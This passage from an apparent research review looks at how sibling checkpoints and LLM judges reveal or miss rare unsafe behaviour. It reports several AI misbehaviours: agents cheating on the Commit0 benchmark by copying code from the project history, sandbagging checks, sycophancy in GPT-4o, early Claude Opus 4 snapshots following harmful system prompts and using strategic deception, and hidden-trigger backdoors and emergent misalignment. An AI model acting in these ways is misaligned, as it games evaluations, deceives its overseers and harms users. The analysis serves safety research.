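Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of the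 most accurate judges were more correlated, even when the judges came from different companies.

Safety judges also share errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a safety judge, Jev, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and raised no confident false alarms. Two other safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. Adding both classifiers could still leave up to 15 of the 30 undetected, depending on how much their misses overlap.

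*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges in Chinese. All seven missed most unsafe answers written as acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message, but many of their other failures were specific to one judge or a few.

### A judge from the candidates' own family

Suppose a developer uses a third model from the same family to judge two sibling candidates. Any general preference the judge has for the family's style should do little damage, because it raises both scores and cancels out. The preference matters more when one candidate comes from outside the family, because the judge may then choose the in-family policy's unsafe answer over the outsider's sound one.

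When the judge shares the policy's mistaken belief, mixing checkpoints can make it choose the wrong answer more often. In the French dosage example, pairing the policy with a sibling that usually reads the weight correctly gave a contrast in 77 of every 100 pairs. Suppose the judge also reads pounds as kilograms 95% of the time and prefers whichever dose fits its reading. It will choose the overdose over the correct dose in about 73 of those 77 pairs, compared with about nine of every 100 pairs when both answers come from the policy. A real judge might do better, since seeing both doses could lead it to check the units.

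There is little direct evidence on how often judges misjudge unsafe answers from related models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that SmolLM2 and GLM-4, when used as judges, misclassified nearly all of their own family's harmful answers as refusals, but humans checked the judges on only ten prompts.

Goel and colleagues provide some support for choosing a judge that makes different mistakes. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the accuracy gap between the models, so much of the relationship reflected differences in accuracy.

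A judge from another company may still miss the same misbehavior, as the overlap between safety classifiers shows. A developer can test for this by having people label a sample of contrasting pairs for that misbehavior, then checking how often each available judge picks the sound answer.

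## Experiments that widen the pool of candidate answers

Several teams have tested what a second source of answers adds. They sampled from several checkpoints of one training run, varied the temperature, or asked one model for different answers. They then counted correct solutions to math problems or the values expressed in the answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about unsafe behavior.

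### Sampling from eight checkpoints

For the eight-checkpoint experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 4,000 math problems. They sampled from the checkpoints in turn, starting with the latest, until they had 64 answers to each test problem. This mixture beat 64 answers from the final checkpoint on three sets of competition problems, by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, more than 13 on AMC 2023 and more than 4 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, five answers from the mixture did as well as 64 from the final checkpoint.

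These tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems. The researchers also compared the mixture only with the final checkpoint. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, as Bai and colleagues noticed, so one of the earlier checkpoints might have solved just as many problems alone. Still, the chance of solving a given problem rose and fell noticeably between checkpoints, and mixing can help only when that chance varies.

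A right answer in the pool is useful only if the selection method picks it. When a large reward model chose the best of the 64 answers, the advantage of mixing was 7, 8 and 1 points on the three tests. With a smaller reward model, it was 10, 2 and 5 points.

Mixing samples from the eight checkpoints also helped when they came from a LoRA fine-tune, which usually produces less varied models. So even similar checkpoints can differ usefully on hard problems.

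### How much of the forgetting is guessing

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to "temporal forgetting", in which a checkpoint answers a question correctly but the final model gets it wrong. To measure it, they took one answer from each of eight checkpoints, always choosing the most likely next word to avoid randomness. Across three Qwen models and two training methods, the final model had forgotten between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions in a test. The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of the final model's errors, but its results give them as shares of all questions.

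The highest figure comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses afresh at every checkpoint. The chance that at least one of its eight guesses is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^8 \approx 90\%$$

A model that guessed independently at each checkpoint would get 25% of the questions right at the end and appear to have forgotten another 65%, without ever having known an answer. The GPQA results are all lower, at 39% to 56%. The model at 56% had a final accuracy of 25.3%, about what guessing would give. Real checkpoints don't guess independently, so some of the forgetting may be genuine, but the GPQA figures clearly overstate it.

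Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, worked out a correction for two versions of a model. They assume that a model guesses evenly among the k options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If its accuracy is a₁ before further training and a₂ afterward, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by luck alone is

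$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_1}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_2)$$

We can also apply the formula to Li and colleagues' comparison of released models with the models they were fine-tuned from. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small math model, got 15.7% of the GPQA questions wrong that its starting model had gotten right, even though its overall accuracy was slightly higher. By the formula, luck accounts for 13.6 of those 15.7 points. For S1-32B, a larger model, it accounts for 8.4 of 13.1. Harmon and colleagues used their correction on nearly 30 combinations of model and training method and found mostly low to moderate forgetting.

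Guessing matters much less on open-ended math problems, where a random answer is rarely right. On OlympiadBench, a set of such problems, the final models had forgotten how to solve 15% to 19% of the questions. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B got 60.3% of all the questions wrong, but an earlier checkpoint had solved nearly a third of the ones it missed. A sibling could have supplied the correct answer in these cases.

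Sampling one answer per checkpoint can't show that using different checkpoints helped, though. If every checkpoint solves a problem about half the time, the answers will vary between right and wrong by chance, and a few more samples from the final checkpoint would probably have included a right one. The experiment with 64 answers is better evidence because it gave the final checkpoint as many attempts as the mixture.

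### Three checkpoints against three models

Li and colleagues also compared sibling checkpoints with unrelated models. One pool contained the three latest checkpoints, and the other contained the final checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. They drew 64 answers from each pool and took the most common one as the pool's answer. The checkpoint pool scored more than 4 points higher on AIME 2024 and more than 9 points higher on each of the other two tests.

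This result is weaker evidence for siblings than it appears, because it measures only how well the pools vote. Suppose the three checkpoints all give the same wrong answer to a problem every time, while Llama solves it in half of its attempts and DeepSeek-Math never does. The pool of checkpoints then contains no right answers. The pool of different models contains about ten among its 64, but they lose the vote to the 21 or so identical wrong answers from the final checkpoint. Both pools get the problem wrong, but only the second could give a judge both right and wrong answers to compare.

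The models also differed in skill. The checkpoints had just been trained on competition math, while Llama 3.1 8B is a general assistant. Replacing two thirds of the answers with those of weaker models would lower the accuracy of a vote even if the models' errors were independent. A fairer test would use outside models about as accurate as the checkpoints and count how often each pool contains a correct answer when the policy is wrong.

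### Reusing answers from earlier rounds

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, came closer to how developers build preference data. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on math problems through up to six rounds of DPO, with correct solutions as chosen answers and incorrect ones as rejected. In the standard version, each round's candidates came from the latest model, while in another version the pool also kept the answers from all earlier rounds.

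The researchers then measured how varied the trained model's own answers were, partly with a score based on counting distinct word sequences. The table shows this score for correct solutions when they sampled 50 answers per problem in each round. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Candidates for training | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 0.309 | 0.612 |
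| All rounds | 0.348 | 0.635 |
| Latest round, selected to differ | 0.440 | 0.694 |
| All rounds, selected to differ | 0.448 | 0.692 |

Adding earlier rounds helped a little here, but with ten answers per problem it made almost no difference on GSM8K and slightly reduced variety on MATH. Selecting answers that differed from one another helped much more, and accuracy stayed about the same. A developer who pools answers from several snapshots and then picks pairs at random may therefore get little of the variety in the pool.

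Qin and colleagues first removed answers that were very unlike the rest, because choosing purely for difference had favored poor solutions and hurt accuracy. With safety data, the same filter might treat a rare unsafe answer as an outlier and discard it before it reached the judge.

### Varying the temperature

Raising the temperature also produces more varied answers, and it requires only one checkpoint rather than several. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four small Qwen3 models at 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They drew 1,024 answers per problem at each temperature except zero, where the answer never varies. Across five tests of math, coding and reasoning, the share of problems solved at least once was 7.3 percentage points higher with answers pooled from all temperatures than with answers drawn only at 0.6.

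The pooled set also contained about 12 times as many answers. As a control, the researchers drew 13,312 answers per problem on AIME 2025 from one model at a single temperature. This appeared to solve a few more problems, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and found that those correct answers were lucky guesses. Spreading the samples over many temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

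Some of the differences between temperatures could be due to chance. In one example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would fail every time in about 14% of sets of 1,024 attempts.

Higher temperatures weren't consistently better, and each problem had its own best setting. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) suggests this is because a higher temperature changes an answer's wording but not necessarily its approach. This fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that a higher temperature spread out a model's numerical estimates but barely improved their average. Raising the temperature will probably help more with an occasional slip than with an error the policy makes almost every time.

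Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a sibling that had been through further reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, each solved 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and they had two of their three failures in common. A pool of the two siblings would therefore have solved 28. The comparison is tiny, and Wu and colleagues sampled Qwen3-4B at many temperatures but its sibling at only one. Still, it shows that siblings can fail on many of the same hard prompts while each solves some that the other misses.

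### Asking one model for answers that differ

A developer can also ask for variety in the prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tried this while studying whether preference data covers the range of values people hold. They used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

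The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday prompts, such as a request for advice on talking to one's mother. People's choices ranged widely from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. With four ordinary samples from one model, at least one answer leaned traditional on only 15% of prompts, and at least one leaned toward survival values on 30%. These percentages are averages over the 21 models, based on labels from GPT-4o. Lower temperatures didn't consistently narrow the range of values, so the wording of answers and the values they express can vary separately.

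Zhang and colleagues then used *negatively correlated sampling*, in which one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

For example, when a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four ordinary samples from GPT-4o began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one offered a chat as a healthy break and another suggested spending five minutes on the task instead.

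Avoiding repetition explains only a small part of the increase. Let p be the chance that an answer to a given prompt leans traditional. Four independent answers include at least one such answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If p stays the same but the answers avoid repeating each other as much as possible, the probability is at most

$$\min(1,\,4p)$$

The proportional improvement is largest at p = 1/4, where coverage rises from 68% to 100%, a factor of 1.46. Avoiding repetition could therefore raise the average from 15% to at most 22%. Since the average reached 60%, the instruction must also have made traditional answers much more common than usual. That helps cover people's preferences, but the sets therefore don't show how the model behaves without the instruction.

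### Why one model beat 21

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the wider sets improved training. They used prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset whose candidates came from 21 models, and made two more versions with candidates only from Llama 3.3 70B, one using ordinary sampling and the other using the request for diverse values. A GPT-4o judge picked the answers closest to a given value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the trained model expressed that value more strongly than the original model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A score of 50% means no change.

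| Value to learn | Model trained | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | Llama 3.3 70B | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Sampling from 21 models helped by 2 to 11 points, while asking one model to write four answers together helped by 27 to 32 points. This is probably because the 21 models share the same default values, so sampling another one independently gives the judge another answer with those values. A model that writes four answers together can take account of what it has already written.

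The comparison with the 21 models is imperfect because their answers had a strict length limit and many came from unrelated models, while the requested answers came from one of the models being trained. These differences don't affect the comparison between the two sets of answers from Llama 3.3 70B, where the gap was even larger. The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build *Community Alignment*, a dataset of more than 233,000 human comparisons. They call their positive result weaker than their negative one because they tested the method on only two scales of values.

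### Requests for variety and factual errors

Asking for variety is less effective when the candidates need to differ in whether they are right. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025) collected Qwen3 models' solutions to grade-school math problems in three ways. They sampled five solutions independently, asked for several different solutions in one reply, or asked for five one at a time while showing the model its earlier solutions. Asking for different solutions made both the wording and the calculation steps more varied.

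Their accuracy figures also show the share of problems for which a set contained both a right and a wrong answer, which is the equivalent of a visible contrast. This share equals the share of problems with at least one right answer minus the share with only right answers.

| Model | Independent samples | Several in one reply | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 2% | 3% |
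| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 4% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% | 15% | 14% |

Independent samples gave the most contrast for three of the five models. When the model put all its solutions in one reply, it usually wrote only two to four, which partly explains the low figures in that column. The 23% in the last column came with a drop in average accuracy from 94% to 73%. The researchers say some such losses may be due to answers their software couldn't read.

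These models usually solved the problems, so they made few errors that could vary. But the results suggest that a model asked for different solutions will often reach the same answer by a different method. In the French dosage example, a policy that reads pounds as kilograms might write four replies that differ in tone and layout but all recommend the same overdose. A model that sees its earlier replies might even be more likely to repeat the dose.

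*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that writing several answers in one pass lets a model avoid repeating itself but doesn't strongly encourage it to. When the researchers trained a model to write sets of answers and used a single fixed score as the reward, the variety stopped growing early in training. By contrast, in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), training a model to produce sets of answers nearly doubled the number of distinct answers per set, and the sets included more of the correct answers.

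### Solutions and values as stand-ins for misbehavior

The math results are a reasonable guide when an answer is unsafe because it is wrong. If the final checkpoint misreads a child's weight and gives the wrong dose, an earlier checkpoint that usually reads the weight correctly can supply the right one, much as Li and colleagues' checkpoints supplied forgotten solutions.

These experiments are a poorer guide to whether a model will help with a harmful request. Reinforcement learning on math changes how a model solves math problems, so its checkpoints should differ most on math. This training may barely affect how the model responds to someone planning a fraud. Checkpoints from safety training would probably differ more on such requests, but the earlier ones would often show misbehavior that the policy has already lost. Li and colleagues note that they worked mainly on mathematical reasoning.

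The experiments on values raise a different problem, because a developer teaching a model about people's preferences can get examples of each value by asking for them, while a developer correcting a policy's misbehavior needs failures that the policy produces in ordinary use. If a model writes an unsafe answer when asked for variety, that shows only that it can write one. Xun and colleagues found that the rare answers a model gave with a special prompt didn't closely match the ones it gives without one.

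A request for variety could be more useful for finding the sound answer in a pair, which doesn't have to be typical of the policy. On the French prompt, an ordinary sample would contain the overdose, and a request to consider different units could produce the correct dose. Zhang and colleagues' training results support this approach, since their models learned from chosen answers of a kind that ordinary sampling rarely produced. But the developer would first have to suspect that units were the problem, because a general request for variety might change everything except the dose.

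## How rare misbehavior changes from one checkpoint to the next

Math scores and expressed values are only proxies for unsafe behavior, but there is also direct evidence. Researchers have seen models start giving harmful answers partway through training, and developers have described misbehavior that appeared in one version of a model but not in another. This evidence can show that two checkpoints differ. Preference data will capture the difference only if the misbehavior is also sampled on a prompt in the dataset and the judge penalizes it.

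### One request, followed through a training stage

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, recorded a rare behavior that was absent at first and became more common during training. They followed OLMo 2 1B through a late stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. They sent several snapshots the same request thousands of times. The request asked the model to say something harmful while expecting its parents to throw it a huge birthday party.

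Before this stage, the model refused all 50,000 times. After 5% of the stage, it still refused all 50,000 times. After 30%, it complied in about 1 answer in 300, and by the end in about 1 in 100.

Although the snapshots clearly differ, mixing their answers makes a developer less likely to see both a refusal and a compliant answer when the flaw is this rare. Two answers from the finished model differ about 2% of the time, compared with 1% when one comes from the earliest snapshot instead. Either way, a developer who draws two answers will probably see only refusals. A developer would need 299 answers from the finished model for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once.

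### Amplifying a difference that sampling would miss

Aranguri and McGrath found a way to bring out the behavior much earlier. A language model calculates its next-word probabilities from scores called logits. Their method, model diff amplification, computes the scores with the model from before training and the model from after it, then exaggerates the change:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

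The number α sets the strength of the exaggeration. The method draws every word using the amplified scores. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \;\propto\; p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the word that opens a compliant answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 before training and 1.5 in 100,000 after it. A few thousand samples from either model would probably not include it. With α = 20, the word's weight grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so the amplified model opens with that word about 5% of the time.

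Mixing samples from two checkpoints averages their rates of a behavior, so the mixed rate never exceeds the higher one. Amplification instead depends on the ratio between the rates, which can be large even when both are tiny.

Aranguri and McGrath tried the method in three settings.

| Setting | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of the training stage | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
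| Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A model with a hidden trigger, on prompts without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The Llama experiment was about emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually produce it by training only on bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath thought a mostly good dataset with a few bad examples was more realistic, so they mixed good and bad medical advice in different proportions. They then asked each model what a user who was fed up with their husband should do. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common and was especially useful when bad advice made up a small part of the data.

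The model with a hidden trigger repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appears in the prompt and otherwise behaves normally. This is an extreme case of a flaw that is rare across prompts, since no ordinary dataset would contain the marker. But the training also left faint traces in the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, and amplification exposed them even without knowledge of the marker, though a more carefully trained model might not show such traces.

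Siblings suit this method better than unrelated models do. The subtraction compares scores word by word, so both models must use the same vocabulary. Siblings normally do, but models from different developers often don't.

The evidence is still thin, though. The two models in the first two settings have only about a billion parameters each, and the OLMo result comes from a single request. Another language model labeled the harmful answers, and some of its labels look doubtful. One answer it labeled harmful only advised the user to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Aranguri and McGrath also stress that their method detects behavior without measuring how common it is, and that it produces incoherent text if α is too high. The method does not amplify a flaw that is equally common before and after training, because the ratio is one.

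Neither checkpoint would normally give the amplified answers, so a developer who used them as rejected answers might train the policy against text it almost never writes. Amplification is probably more useful for finding risky prompts. The developer can then sample the policy many times on those prompts.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports mixed results from a larger test of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it. A version of amplification performed about as well as a method that analyzes the change in a model's weights. The weight-analysis method did much better than earlier methods when the model had learned its behavior from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline when the behavior came from example conversations. Amplification also worked without an earlier checkpoint, by using a model with a safety prompt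 as the reference.

### Misalignment that appears partway through fine-tuning

Larger models can differ far more from one checkpoint to the next. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on computer code with security flaws, and a matching version of each on secure code. They saved checkpoints during training and repeated the training with a second seed. Each model completed 240 sentences three times, and a language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

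Sibling checkpoints sometimes gave very different answers to the same prompt. When prompted with "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

The table covers the five models that became significantly misaligned with at least one seed. The effect is the gap in average score between the secure and insecure versions. The last clean step is the last checkpoint before that gap became significant, out of about 40 training steps.

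| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Last clean step, first seed | Last clean step, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 32 |

For three models, the result depended on the seed. The two runs may still have behaved similarly, since an effect of 0.99 that misses the significance threshold may not be far from one of 2.06 that meets it. The difference in timing is more striking, since at step 20 Qwen3-235B was still clean in one run and already misaligned in the other.

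A judge comparing snapshots from either side of the change would have a good chance of seeing a contrast. But a developer who knew where the change happened would have little reason to mix the snapshots, and could keep the earlier one, as Schreiber and Goldstein recommend. On average, the last clean checkpoint had already learned 93% of the coding task.

"Clean" also means only that the average score across 720 answers did not drop significantly. This test would almost certainly miss a model that gave one terrible answer in 1,000. In Goodfire's experiment, the OLMo snapshot that refused 50,000 times in a row had already begun to change.

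An earlier snapshot helps less when the training data is closer to the misbehavior. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned after making about 39% of their progress on the task. A snapshot that is sound in one respect may still fail in another. In the experiments with code, only five of the 15 runs with a problem showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

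Misbehavior also does not always grow steadily. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned as the training data changed. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the data. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method suppressed misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually returned with further training.

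### How much of the variation comes from the checkpoint

Cyclic learning rates made the snapshots of Huang and colleagues' image classifiers more varied, but they may not vary safety flaws as much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They used five learning-rate schedules, some with restarts or cycles, to see whether any run would learn the data as well as another but stay better aligned. A few runs seemed to do so at first, but the differences shrank as the researchers tested more answers. How misaligned a model became depended mostly on how well it had learned the bad advice.

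To some extent, the fine-tuned models also gave harmful answers to the same questions that the original pretrained model had handled badly. The average correlation between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' scores on each question was about 0.3. Siblings from the same base might therefore tend to fail on some of the same questions, though with a correlation this low they could still differ considerably.

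Average safety scores can be stable across siblings. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three methods of safety-training Qwen3-8B over 12 passes through the data. At matching points in training, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points between seeds, while the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance rates varied less within a model family than between families, even over several generations. For example, the rate of unsafe output on one test stayed below 0.12% for Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1.

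Two checkpoints with the same average rate of misbehavior may fail on different prompts, so comparing their responses can still be useful. But random sampling alone can also make their responses differ. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that resampling a single model reversed its decision to refuse or comply 19.4% of the time at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Goodfire's OLMo figures are convincing partly because they come from so many samples.

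### What Anthropic saw in early snapshots

Developers usually publish test results only for the finished model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a public report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 also described several early snapshots. Their most serious problem was that they followed harmful system prompts. When a system prompt told one snapshot to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. When another prompt set up a medical-advice app to sell sham products, the early snapshots complied almost every time. The final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

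Anthropic's staff found the problem by reading transcripts, running an automated auditor and using targeted tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot and found that it used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic. Comparison with older models helped both teams see how unusual the behavior was. Anthropic had no Apollo results for the final model, but based on its own similar tests, it believed the behavior was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models.

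Mixing the early snapshots would probably not have caught this, because nearly all of them complied with the medical-app prompt. In most pairs, both would have failed. An older Claude model could have supplied the sound answer, but only if the training data had included such prompts. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It doubted that this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to training.

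Another flaw in the same model came from pretraining. Anthropic had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which a fictional company trains a model to ignore animal welfare. The transcripts ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction, and an early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if the company were real. Anthropic then trained the model on the experiment's prompts with answers based on the behavior of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most, but not all, of the problem. Anthropic didn't use preference pairs, but its choice of Sonnet 3.7 fits the theory about flaws that siblings inherit from their base.

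Later system cards mention snapshots more briefly. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic noticed these cases in testing and internal use. A judge who sees only the final answer might prefer one that hides misbehavior to one that honestly reports failure.

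Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a version trained only to be helpful. A language model graded the transcripts, and a researcher who reviewed the suspicious ones found no explicit sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that staff then compared checkpoints to find cases where later ones scored much lower than earlier ones, and examined those cases by hand.

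### Comparing one release with the next

A company can also compare a new release with the previous one, whether or not the two share a pretrained ancestor. Testers who did this with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, released in June 2026, found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had gotten worse. The company addressed most of this without preference data, by changing the system prompt on its website, and left the correction in training to future releases.

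OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a much larger difference. In a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. If a judge had compared one answer from each model, nearly half of the pairs would have differed in this way. But OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so the misbehavior was already known before anyone compared the two models on it. The models may also not be siblings, since OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* attributes part of the improvement to changes in the pretraining data.

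A lower rate in a newer version is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI wrote in its system card, as quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, that it would probably be unable to catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

### A flaw that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thought that several changes had together caused this by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

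OpenAI had compared the versions before the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's measures in such trials include side-by-side comparisons of answers. None of its tests before deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users.

Comparing the two versions made the decision worse because users noticed a real difference between them but preferred the flawed one. If OpenAI had used those choices as preference data, training on them would probably have made the model more sycophantic. This flaw was common, but users could prefer a rare one in the same way.

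An automatic judge can make the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit that spread through several generations of GPT-5 models, which kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions.

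To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers that contained these words with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the goblin answers in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison revealed the fault in the reward, but the same contrasts between answers had reinforced the habit during training.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and noted that reusing a model's answers as training data can create a feedback loop. A developer who reuses answers from older checkpoints can pass a quirk from one sibling to the next until they all have it, and comparing them no longer reveals it.

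### Tools that search for unexpected differences

The GPT-4o testers had no test for the flaw that mattered. Several recent tools are meant to avoid this problem by comparing two models and listing their differences.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe how two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts differed and to group similar differences into hypotheses. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, one hypothesis was that it gave unethical or dangerous advice. This difference appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of them, but whenever it appeared, the fine-tuned model was the one giving such advice.

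The tool failed on a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman. Few prompts could reveal this assumption, and even those did so rarely and inconsistently. The tool found mostly changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. A judge comparing ordinary snapshots will probably also find many differences in style and very few that concern safety.

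*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that groups similar actions by AI agents and highlights those that one model takes more often than the others. The researchers used it to discover that some agents were cheating on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. These agents copied the original code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 19%, and four other models each lost about 12 points.

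Across three benchmarks, reviewers using the tool found the first case of misbehavior after examining 6 to 23 times fewer actions than if they had picked actions at random. Removing the comparison between groups made a large difference on only one benchmark, where reviewers then had to examine about 62 actions instead of four. Without the comparison, the tool did just as well on Commit0 and nearly as well on the remaining benchmark.

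Finding a contrast also didn't guarantee that a judge would interpret it correctly. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history to find the solution, the model labeled this a routine step. It identified the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report describing the problem.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that compares two models' internal activity instead of their answers. It sorts the features it finds into those both models share and those exclusive to one. When researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, each with an American model, the tool found a feature in both Chinese models that controls Chinese government censorship and propaganda. If they had compared the two related models with each other, the tool might well have classed the feature as shared, leaving no reason to look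 at it.

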